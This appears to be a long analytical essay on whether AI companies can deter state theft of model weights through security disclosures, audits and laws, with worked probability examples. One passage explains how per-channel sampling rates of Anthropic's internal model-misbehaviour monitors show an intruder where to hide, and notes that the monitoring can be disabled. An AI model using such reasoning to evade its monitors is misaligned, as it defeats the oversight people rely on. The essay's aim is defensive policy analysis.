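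He wants model weights guarded so well that stealing them costs much more than recreating them, and he offers two precedents. Companies routinely protect the master cryptographic keys behind secure websites, which the whole internet depends on and some of which would be worth billions to a thief. States have guarded nuclear weapons well enough that anyone who wants one is better off building it than stealing it.

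In the running example, each attempt costs the state $50 million, so a successful theft costs an average of $250 million from a weak company and $5 billion from a strong one. A state that could train an equally good model for $1 billion should steal from the weak company but build its own model rather than steal from the strong one. If it can't tell which kind of company it faces, it will estimate the cost of a successful theft at about $480 million and choose theft. Brundage's comparison therefore changes a state's behavior only when the state knows roughly how good the defenses are.

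The choice between stealing a model and building one also depends on whether the state is able to build. Brundage attributes much of the American lead over Chinese companies to computing power and expects export controls on chips to widen that lead. A government that can't get enough chips to train a rival model has no easy alternative to theft, so the controls may also make the weights more tempting to steal. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, but a modest number might be enough for the most important uses.

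Brundage's precedents are also easier cases than protecting model weights. A company can keep a tiny master key in a vault, but a popular model's weights have to sit on many chips that serve customers all day. He considers confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip while the chip processes it, a key part of the solution. But he acknowledged that the versions then available could not handle production-size models, and that nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. He wants governments to help pay for the research and companies to share the results, because no single company can afford to do all of it.

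His argument is strongest as a case for defense, whether or not defense deters attacks. With the $10 billion prize, the state attacks strong and weak companies alike. After twenty attempts, it has a 98.8% chance of having robbed the weak company but only an 18% chance of having robbed the strong one. At one attempt a month, it would need five months on average to succeed against the weak company and more than eight years against the strong one. By then the stolen model would probably be far out of date. The defenses work this way whatever the state believes about them, and if it underestimates them, it wastes its money and may lose some of its tools.

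### Attacks that never happened

A company that sees no attacks may have deterred them, may be of no interest to spies, or may have been robbed without noticing. The last possibility is serious. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* compares leaked target lists from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, with publicly known attacks. Most of the targets never became public. A low number of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that defenses deter. Historians still argue about how well deterrence worked during the Cold War, even though they have far better records for that period.

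Counting attacks before and after a company improves its security can mislead as well, because better security usually includes better monitoring. Suppose a company faces 50 attempts a year and notices 20% of them, or 10. It then upgrades its defenses, half of the attackers give up, and it notices 60% of the remaining 25 attempts, or 15. The company has recorded a 50% increase in attempts, even though the actual number fell by half.

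The LoJack research avoided this problem because owners reported stolen cars in much the same way whether or not the device was available. A comparable study of AI companies would need a measure that does not depend on a company's own alarms. For example, an internet provider might count hostile scans of a company's network, or researchers might track how often strangers try to recruit employees. If several companies adopted a well-publicized defense at different times, and attempts fell at each of them soon afterwards but not at the others, that would be good evidence of deterrence. If attempts on their suppliers rose at the same time, that would suggest the spies were only trying to get in through the suppliers instead. But there are few leading AI companies, and they rarely publish such figures.

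Experiments could help answer part of this question. Researchers could let testers choose among networks or walk away with their fee, and deduct money for each failed attempt. In the Tularosa study, by contrast, testers were ordered to attack. By telling testers different things about the defenses, researchers could measure how beliefs affect the decision to attack. These testers would still differ from an intelligence service whose government has told it to get a particular model regardless of expense or risk.

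The most direct evidence would come from the attackers' own files, such as a planning document in which a spy service drops a company from its target list because the operation looked too likely to fail. Historians got such documents from East Germany only after the state had collapsed.

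## What do AI companies' published security levels tell a state attacker?

Several AI companies publish which attackers they are preparing for. They write these documents for governments, customers and the public, but a foreign intelligence service can also use them to learn something about a company's defenses without probing its network or recruiting its staff. Anthropic's documents are unusually detailed, and in them the company states plainly that it does not claim to stop a determined state.

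### Which attackers Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's similarly named security levels and cover misuse of a model as well as theft of its weights. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls as part of the change.

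Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the thieves that Level 3 controls should stop: hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, and employees without access to the systems that handle model weights. The list also includes state hackers who use familiar techniques against many targets at once. It leaves out state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example by combining attack methods in a new way or compromising an employee.

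Anthropic justified leaving out state attackers by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. But a state that gains little from a model's knowledge of weapons may still want to steal it to help with hacking or to catch up in AI research. The exclusion reflected how dangerous Anthropic thought theft by a state would be, rather than how likely a state was to attempt it.

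The company also narrowed its claims about insiders that month. According to its policy changelog, it had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, whether or not a state was involved. An insider counts as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have or can request access to systems that process the weights. A spy recruiter could learn from this definition which employees would be most useful, but a competent one would start with them anyway.

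Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, kept these exclusions but gave a different reason for them. In 2025 the company had said that sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers would gain little. In the new report it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The report also lists ten notable security controls. Anthropic redacted a detail about one of them, the rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. It also redacted an entire appendix, including its title, and cited public safety both times.

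### From a commitment to a recommendation

That same month, Anthropic rewrote its policy on what protections future models will need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that earlier versions implied the company would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptably low. Their requirements for future models included a security standard roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop standard operations by leading cyber powers. A footnote let Anthropic relax its protections if competitors did not match them.

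Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) only recommends that level of security, as a standard for the whole industry. The recommendation covers models that could greatly help well-supported teams create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the recommendation alone, because a developer that slowed down while others raced ahead would lose its influence. Its own plan for models that accelerate research includes ambitious security research and much more thorough monitoring of AI development inside the company, but no promise to reach SL4.

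Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. The change matters more to a state planning several years ahead. If it believed the old policy, it would have expected Anthropic's defenses to improve as its models became more valuable. Under the new one, the value of the weights may rise faster than the difficulty of stealing them. Even the recommendation stops short of SL5, which RAND designed for top-priority state operations. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says SL5 isn't currently possible. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps the same division between commitments and recommendations.

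Anthropic also publishes a roadmap with dates. It aims to complete a strong majority of its listed key security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its long-term security research from May to September to work on those improvements first. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

An attacker can use dates like these to decide when to act. Suppose a state believes an attack has a 20% chance of success today but will have only a 1% chance after July 2027. In the running example, it can expect to gain $150 million by attacking now and to lose $40 million by attacking later. It might also break in early and leave hidden access that could survive the security improvements.

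The August 2026 Risk Report went further. According to the blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently protect its weights from sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods. It expects the problem to get worse for three reasons:

- New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies.
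- AI is improving faster than defenses are maturing, so determined attackers are getting ahead.
- As the company makes it more difficult to misuse its models or copy their abilities through ordinary access, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The report also revealed a new target for theft. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic uses heavily for its own work and does not plan to sell. Zvi quotes Anthropic as calling it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest model available to outside customers. A state can buy access to most commercial models or get around the restrictions, but it can get Model 2 only by breaking in or recruiting an insider.

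### What a state learns from an exclusion

States have more reason to believe Anthropic when it admits a weakness than when it claims a strength, because the admission could invite an attack. By excluding states from its security claim, Anthropic is only declining to claim that its controls would be enough to stop them. It still has some defenses against states, since a control that blocks a criminal's fake login page also blocks a spy's.

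In the running example, suppose every weak company says that states are out of scope, and one strong company in ten says the same out of caution. A state that first thought a company was equally likely to be weak or strong should, after hearing this, be only 9% sure that it is strong. The state's estimate of its chance of success rises from 10.5% to 18.3%, which could change its decision.

A state that values the weights at $1 billion would attack whether or not the company admitted it was weak. The admission changes the state's decision only if the weights are worth between about $274 million and $476 million to it. In that range, the state would attack if the company admitted it was weak but not if the company said nothing. If the state had already been 90% sure that the company was weak, the range would shrink to between $253 million and $276 million. The admission therefore does little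 harm if states already suspect the weakness or value the weights so highly that they would attack anyway.

The statement about the whole industry could have a wider effect. A state that believed no AI company had strong defenses would no longer hesitate for fear of picking one that did. But Anthropic knows much less about its competitors' defenses than its own, so a state should give less weight to what Anthropic says about them.

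A company can also describe a defense honestly and be wrong, so a state that reads the description can't be sure the defense is working. The February report described filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons. ai.rud.is reports that these filters had been off for contractors' conversations since May 2025 and stayed off until April 2026, affecting about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned them off also stopped the company from recording what they would have caught. In a separate report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its processes, including its security processes, and that this standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

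### What other companies and outside graders publish

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, used RAND's scale to recommend security of about SL2 for models that could significantly help someone make mass-casualty weapons, and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. SL2 is two levels below SL4, the level meant to withstand routine state operations, so a state would learn that the company had not designed the SL2 protection to stop state attackers. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind said its adoption of these measures might depend on what other developers did.

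The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described the company's security controls in general terms, such as layered defenses, tightly limited access and independent audits, and did not match them to RAND's levels. For models with "critical" capabilities, OpenAI said it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A state can learn less from this framework than from Google DeepMind's numbers or Anthropic's exclusions, and the framework gives it little reason to think OpenAI's defenses are strong.

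These promises are less firm than they may look. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce AI risks, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous thresholds. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. It gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

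A spy would learn little from these grades about the odds of a successful theft. The panel relied on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, and did not try to break in. The index's 37 indicators cover matters such as user privacy and whistleblower protections, but none is devoted to the security of model weights. A company could earn a good grade for a clear, well-governed plan that its engineers had not finished carrying out, while one with excellent security but no published plan would do badly.

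### The case for candor

If publishing its weaknesses helps attackers even slightly, a company needs a reason to do it. One reason is that governments base plans on how safe they think the model weights are. A government that believes its companies can keep their models from a rival may treat a technological lead as secure when the rival could erase it with one theft. It is also unlikely to pay for better defenses if companies give the impression that they already have them.

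A company could describe its security privately to its own government, but not to every customer, researcher and voter. Anthropic (2026) argued in a June policy proposal that developers should have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish what they find, and answer to a government agency. Customers deciding whether to build on a model also have reason to want to know whether a foreign state could steal it and study it for flaws.

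Williams and Freund argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't follow in practice. Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission would have triggered very costly protections or a pause. But Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Zvi, who began as a skeptic of the risk reports, now credits the company with disclosing alarming facts it did not have to reveal, though his approval assumes that it isn't leaving out the worst of them.

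States probably knew most of this already. RAND had published a similar judgment in 2024, and Anthropic's exclusion mainly confirmed what a well-informed intelligence service would have assumed.

Admitting weakness may also make a later claim of strength more believable. Suppose Anthropic announces that its defenses can now stop state attackers. If every company that had become strong would announce this, but only one in five weak companies would do so falsely, a state that had been 50% sure of the company's strength should now be 83% sure, which is above the 79% needed to deter it in the running example. A company that has always called itself secure has no such change to announce. As with any claim of strength, the announcement is credible only if few weak companies would bluff.

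On balance, the exclusion of states seems to be a fairly cheap admission. Other details in the same documents could help an attacker more.

### Five kinds of disclosure

A company can disclose that a defense exists, how well it has performed in tests, how it works, its exact settings, or its known gaps. These disclosures differ in how much they affect an attacker's beliefs and how much they help the attacker break in.

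| What the company reveals | Example | Effect on a state's beliefs | Help to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Two people must approve access" | Small, because weak companies can adopt the same rule | Usually small |
| Tested strength | "Three expert teams tried for a month and failed" | Large, if the state believes it | Small |
| Mechanism | How an employee requests and receives approval | Moderate | Varies |
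| Exact settings | The transfer size that triggers an alarm | Small | Often large |
| Known gaps | "Contractors' laptops are exempt" | Makes the company look weaker | Large |

By this sorting, a company that wants to deter states should publish how well its defenses performed in tests and keep their exact settings and known gaps secret. In February, Anthropic reported that an AI system that monitors its coding models for sabotage caught 91% of 187 simulated attempts, but it gave no comparable figure for how often its controls stop a team of professional thieves.

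The August report shows how publishing exact settings can help an attacker. ai.rud.is lists the share of Anthropic's internal AI use that the company's automated monitors examine. The monitors look for misbehavior by Anthropic's own models, not for spies, but an intruder might use one of those models to search the company's systems. One monitor examines 25% of the important actions taken through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal requests in which a model uses tools. If the monitor picked independently, it would have only an 18% chance of examining any of an intruder's 100 requests in the 0.2% group, but it would almost certainly examine at least one of 100 important coding-tool actions.

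As with air marshals, announcing that random checks happen does little harm, but publishing a separate check rate for each channel shows an intruder where to hide. Anthropic also acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable this monitoring. It withheld the details, partly to keep them out of future AI models' training data.

### Which of the ten controls lose little when known

Anthropic's disclosures about the ten controls in the February report are mostly of the safer kinds. The company says that the controls exist and roughly what they do, but gives few of their settings.

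| Control | Loss if attackers know about it | Details worth hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave | Little, since a thief must still move a huge file slowly | The rate that triggers an alarm |
| A second employee's approval for access to the weights | Little, since a thief must still deceive or recruit two people | Who approves requests, and any exceptions |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | Little | The list of approved programs, which a thief could search for flaws |
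| Physical security keys for signing in | Almost none, since the keys do not work on fake login pages | How staff replace a lost key |
| Only approved devices can reach the weights | Little | How the company approves a new device |
| No copying of weights to outside cloud storage | Little | Permitted locations and exemptions |
| Hourly sign-in for the most powerful accounts | Some, since a thief learns how long stolen access lasts | The time limit, which is already public |
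| Separate network zones | Little | The map of zones and the links between them |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Little if attackers know only that it exists | The detection rules and blind spots |
| Sensitive requests accepted only from approved network locations | Little, since a thief must first get inside one | Which locations have approval |

The hourly sign-in is the only control published with an exact setting, and an intruder would discover that setting the first time a session expired. Publishing more detail would weaken monitoring more than any other control.

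Exceptions to a security rule can matter more than the rule. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of recruiting any given employee. If a rule means it must recruit two particular employees, and its chances with each are independent, its chance of success falls to 1%, even if the company publishes the rule. But if one engineer can bypass the rule in an emergency, the state needs only that engineer, and its chance is 10% again.

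According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls in the August report but redacted them and did not reveal which six controls they apply to. There are 210 possible combinations, so the redaction hides a good deal. Still, a state that has to get past three of the controls can infer that at least one of them probably has a caveat, with a 97% chance if every combination is equally likely. It cannot tell whether that caveat is a serious hole or a minor qualification.

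Redaction also hides information only from outsiders. Anthropic shares the full version of its roadmap with all full-time employees. For another of its risk reports, Anthropic said it had made the text it had redacted available to its technical employees generally. A state that recruits one of these employees may be able to read the redacted text. Sharing it widely also has a benefit, because employees who know about a gap can press the company to close it or object if a redaction hides something the public should know.

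By itself, the list of controls does little to deter a state. Many of the ten controls are standard practice, so weak companies could publish a similar list without lying. If every strong company and 60% of weak ones could publish one, the list would raise a state's confidence that the company is strong only from 50% to about 63%. The state would still estimate its chance of success at 8%, which is high enough that it would attack.

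Anthropic's most interesting disclosure for deterrence may be its October 2024 statement that it planned to install decoys, including fake model weights. A thief who knows this has to check that a stolen file is real, which takes time and may set off an alarm.

### What the law makes companies publish

Anthropic volunteered most of these details, but governments have begun to require some disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large AI developers publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. Developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has published a separate framework to meet its legal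 obligations.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Fines that size probably wouldn't stop a company with weak security from bluffing. If the theft of its weights would cost the company $1 billion, deterring one attack with a 20% chance of success would save it $200 million on average. The company might worry more about the damage to its reputation if the lie came out than about the fine.

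The California law does not always require a company to report a theft by spies. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and a state that quietly copies a model to study it may not injure anyone. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach to publication and redaction, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

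The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI more directly addresses how companies can inform a regulator without informing spies. Signatories must define which attackers their security should stop, including outside groups and insiders, and report on their protections to the EU's AI Office. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, within five days. They only have to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out anything that would undermine their security. A company could therefore tell the AI Office, but not the public, that it cannot stop a particular kind of state attack, though this would give attackers a reason to steal the office's copy of the report.

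## Can an auditor vouch for defenses without describing them?

A company that describes its defenses only to a regulator reveals nothing to foreign spies, but it doesn't discourage them either. An independent auditor might help discourage them by inspecting the defenses in private and publishing only a verdict. A state would then learn how strong the defenses are, but not how to get past them. Financial auditors similarly read a company's confidential records and publish an opinion on its accounts.

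### What a pass is worth

In the running example, half of all companies are strong and half are weak. Suppose an auditor examines all of them and passes 90% of the strong companies and 20% of the weak ones. Out of 100 companies, 45 strong and 10 weak ones pass. A state that sees that a company passed should be 82% sure that it is strong (45 out of 55), which is above the 79% needed to deter the state. Its estimated chance of success falls from 10.5% to about 4.5%, just below the break-even chance of 5%, so it stays away.

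A slightly laxer audit would not deter the state, because the estimate after a pass rises above 5% once weak companies pass more than 24% of the time.

| Audit | Strong companies that pass | Weak companies that pass | State's confidence after a pass | Perceived chance of success | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 5% | 93% | 2.3% | Stays away |
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 82% | 4.5% | Stays away |
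| Lax | 90% | 30% | 75% | 5.8% | Attacks |
| Passes everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10.5% | Attacks |

The strict audit deters best, but it also fails three in ten strong companies, and a state can use published failures to choose its targets. When a company fails the careful audit, the state's estimated chance of success against it rises from 10.5% to 17.9%. A state that valued the weights at only $400 million would have attacked no one before the audit, because a 10.5% chance of stealing them was worth less than the $50 million cost of an attack. After the audit, it would attack the companies that failed, because the higher chance of success is worth more than that cost.

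Audits also reduce attacks by a larger percentage than thefts. If a state stands to gain $1 billion from a theft and attacks each worthwhile-looking company once, the careful audit reduces attacks by 55% but thefts by only 23%. Nearly all thefts are from weak companies, and most weak companies fail the audit and remain targets. To prevent the remaining thefts, the companies that fail have to improve their defenses.

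### Why silence becomes informative

When any company can claim to be secure without proving it, a company that says nothing reveals little. Silence reveals more once companies can prove their claims. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Economists call the process behind this result unraveling.

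Suppose attacks on five companies would succeed 1%, 4%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the time, respectively. An auditor can certify each figure for free. Each company wants to look as strong as possible, because a lower figure deters more states.

1. If no company publishes its figure, a state assumes that each one has the average, 10%.
2. The 1% company publishes to set itself apart. The average for the other four rises to 12.25%.
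3. The 4% company now looks three times as vulnerable as it is, so it publishes too. The average for the remaining three is 15%.
4. The 10% company publishes for the same reason, and then the 15% company does.
5. Only the 20% company is still silent, so the state knows which one it is.

Real companies can stay silent more safely, because a state may not know whether a silent company failed an audit or never had one. If half of the companies in the running example had the careful audit and those that failed hid the result, a state would put its chance of success against a silent company at 12.8%, compared with 17.9% after a published failure. A strong company might also refuse an audit for fear that the auditor would leak its secrets, and the more good reasons companies have to stay silent, the less a state can infer from their silence. A law requiring every company to publish a verdict would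 remove the ambiguity, but it would also identify the weak companies to every foreign intelligence service.

### How much an auditor has to see

Miles Brundage, who argued that companies should protect model weights more heavily than research ideas, has since led a proposal for auditing leading AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that auditors examine whole companies, including the security of their model weights, rather than single products. Even if a company's public service is well protected, a thief could steal the weights through a poorly protected research network.

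The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an auditor's verdict deserves, whereas RAND's security levels grade the defenses themselves. An auditor could therefore conclude with very high assurance that a company's security is terrible. To judge its odds of a successful attack, a state would need to know both which attackers the company can stop and how thoroughly the auditor checked this.

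| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | The model's outputs, selected documents, some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, internal security documents, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas it did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
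| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision it asks about | Tampering with its monitoring tools, collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best current practice and recommended it as a minimum, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

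The lower levels are a poor fit for deterrence. A company with weak defenses has a strong reason to mislead the auditor, because a pass would protect it from attack. Yet an AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word, and an AAL-2 auditor assumes that nobody is deceiving it. An honest company can also be wrong about itself. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had to revise an earlier assessment of weapons risks for the worse when it discovered the eleven-month gap in its filters. An auditor relying on the company's description would have repeated the mistake.

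Higher levels require the auditor to see more secrets, and Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to protect them. Auditors could work at the company's offices on monitored computers, and the company could divide the most sensitive material among them so that no one auditor sees all of it. The board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary, along with the auditor's statement that it is fair. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors do.

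Some of the protection could come from software. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that lets an outsider evaluate a model inside a sealed area of a chip, though only with small models not in commercial use. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing anything else. For example, a company might prove that its logs record no large data transfers. But the proof would not show that the logs are complete, and Brundage and colleagues warn that it is hard to rule out someone leaving a data center with the weights on a USB stick.

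### Certificates and simulated attacks

Many technology companies already pay for outside checks of their security. An accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report after comparing a company's controls with criteria set by the American accountants' professional body. For the more demanding version, Type 2, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for listing its security risks, choosing controls to address them and reviewing the results. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers.

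Neither requires a company to withstand any particular attacker. They provide some evidence that the company does the basics consistently, but a weak company can do that too. If 95% of strong companies and 80% of weak ones had a certificate, seeing one would lower the state's estimate only from 10.5% to 9.7%. Brundage and colleagues note that these conventional checks are mature and common, while outside checks of how companies protect model weights are far less developed.

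A company could learn more by hiring a team to attack it as a state would. British and European financial regulators already have schemes for this, called CBEST and TIBER-EU, in which testers imitate the attackers that intelligence suggests a bank should expect. The published result could be one sentence stating the team's size, time and budget, and whether the team reached the weights.

If a test team was as good as the state, its failure to break in would raise the state's confidence that the defenses are strong only from 50% to 55%, the same increase as from one failed attack by the state itself. A test can be more informative if the company gives the testers a head start, such as a map of the network and an employee's account. If that got them into 80% of weak companies but only 10% of strong ones, a failure to break in would be as informative as a pass in the careful audit.

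But no test fully reproduces a state attack. Brundage and colleagues point out that a real state might succeed where a realistic imitation failed, and that stronger attackers are more expensive to imitate. A rich company could pay for something like RAND's OC4 operation, but it would not spend up to $1 billion on an OC5 operation, and its testers could not legally blackmail an engineer. A state planning an operation that large could reasonably ignore the test result.

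### Judging evidence the public cannot see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already judged evidence that it could not publish. In October 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

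METR did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic revised its report, so METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions. METR also promised another review if the public version changed in any way that affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could publish a different document from the one the auditor approved.

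METR has also published a verdict against Anthropic. The company's February Risk Report argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Whether or not the claim is true, METR's willingness to publish the criticism makes its favorable verdicts more believable.

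METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. A security auditor could make the same kind of statement about a list of controls, to tell readers how much the redactions matter.

These reviews would not deter a spy, because they assess what a model might do rather than whether someone could steal it. But they show that a company will let an outsider read its secrets and then publish an unfavorable opinion.

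### A test that sends no signal

The US government has been much more secretive. In August 2026 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before release. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

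In September the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". At the end of October the government refused to release another 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that these include the seven-page framework itself. The government cited several exemptions, including the one for classified information.

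A state that knows the tests exist but does not know the results still estimates its chance of success at 10.5%. It might treat a model's release as a sign that the company passed. But the framework is voluntary, so the state does not know whether the company took part. It also does not know whether the tests cover the protection of model weights, or how many weak companies would pass them.

Secret tests can still improve defenses. If they led half of the weak companies to become strong, an attack's true average chance of success would fall from 10.5% to 5.75%. A state that didn't know about the improvement would attack as often as before but succeed about half as often. To also deter the state, the government would have to publish at least the standard and the verdicts, though it could keep the test methods and detailed findings secret.

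### Who pays, and how long a verdict lasts

A company can put pressure on an auditor it pays. Brundage and colleagues note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for advising it, before Enron collapsed in scandal. Other professions worry about an auditor's independence when a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor could easily get more than that from one client, because there are so few leading AI companies. It also depends on those companies for access to their next models. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay the auditors instead, but Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these arrangements work.

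Even slight leniency can stop a pass from deterring the state, and letting companies shop for auditors would do more damage. If each company could hire two independent auditors and publish only the better verdict, 36% of weak companies would end up with a pass. The state's estimate after a pass would then be 6.1%, so it would attack. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts partly to stop companies from choosing auditors this way.

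Verdicts also go out of date as companies change their software, staff and data centers. If a strong company had a 2% chance of becoming weak each month, a pass in the careful audit would deter the state for two months, and a pass in the strict audit would deter it for eight.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a verdict lapse automatically when the facts behind it change. They would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, check major events as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing systems continuously. The drawback for deterrence is that if the public can see that a verdict has lapsed, a spy can too, and may guess that something at the company has just gone wrong. A fixed expiration date reveals less because every company's verdict expires on schedule.

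### Auditors as a way in

The Mythos Preview intruders got in through a vendor, and an auditor is another outsider with access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British think tank RUSI with support from Google and advice from 39 experts, examines the risks of giving outsiders access. It covers outside model evaluators rather than security auditors, but many of the risks are the same. A state could steal an evaluator's password or use an account that the company forgot to close when the work ended.

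Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of seven kinds of access as low, medium or high for various threats. Permission to read a model's weights carries a high risk of theft, while asking the model questions is among the safest kinds of access. They rate access to the computers that run a model as high-risk because it is the hardest to detect and revoke, and a security auditor might well need that access. Evaluation results can also help an attacker, since they may reveal known weaknesses and which attacks the company expects. The ratings rest largely on expert judgment, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

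Sharing a model with outsiders can lead to a leak. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A security auditor has less need for a copy of the weights, but its report may describe every serious weakness in the company's defenses. If one firm audited several AI companies, a spy could steal all of those reports at once.

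In the running example, this danger could cancel the benefit of the audit. The state's estimate after a pass assumes that an attack on a strong company succeeds 1% of the time. If the state expected stealing the auditor's files to raise that rate above about 1.7%, its overall estimate would exceed 5%, and it would attack despite the pass.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies screen evaluators, check the evaluators' own security before granting access, and issue credentials that expire automatically. They also suggest secure environments that nobody can export data from. These measures make it harder to steal from an auditor, but the state may not know how well the auditor applies them. The auditor then needs someone to vouch for its own hidden defenses, just as the company did.

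### Would a foreign service believe it?

A foreign intelligence service has reason to suspect an auditor based in the company's home country, because that country's government may want the company to look well defended. The United States apparently used this kind of deception against the Soviets when it fed them false details about stealth aircraft. A little suspicion is enough to undo the effect of a pass. The foreign state attacks if it thinks the careful audit has more than about a 5% chance of being a sham that passes everyone. With the strict audit, it stays away unless it puts that chance above about 16%.

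Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for such skeptics. They think audits at that level might one day verify a US-China agreement on AI safety, using several independent teams and perhaps inspectors from more than one country. But a state that only wants to steal the weights has not agreed to any inspections, and an AI company would be unlikely to let that state's inspectors join the audit.

Deterring a thief requires less proof than verifying a treaty. A government that gives up its weapons because a rival has promised to do the same needs to be nearly certain that the rival isn't cheating, but the state in the running example stays away once it is 79% sure that the company is strong. An auditor's approval could make a foreign intelligence service that confident if the auditor had no financial ties to the company, published its standards, and had a history of failing well-known companies.

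A state attacker can also check an auditor's record against its private knowledge of which companies it has already robbed. If one of those companies passes an audit while the state's spies are still inside its network, the state learns that the audit can miss a serious breach. It may then stop believing the auditor's other verdicts, without the auditor ever finding out why.

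## Do prosecutions and public accusations make theft look costly?

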